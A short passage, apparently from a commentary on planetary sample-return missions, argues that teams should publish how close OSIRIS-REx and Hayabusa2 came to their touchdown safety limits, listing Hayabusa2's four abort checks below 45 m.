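Publishing how close each successful approach came to its limits would help. OSIRIS-REx's calculated 0 per cent probability of unsafe contact is one such figure. During Hayabusa2's first touchdown, four programmed checks below 45 m could each have triggered an abort: finding the target marker, switching from the lidar to the short-range laser, settling at 8.5 m, and reaching the right position and orientation for the final drop. The spacecraft passed all four, but Tsuda and colleagues do not report by how much.
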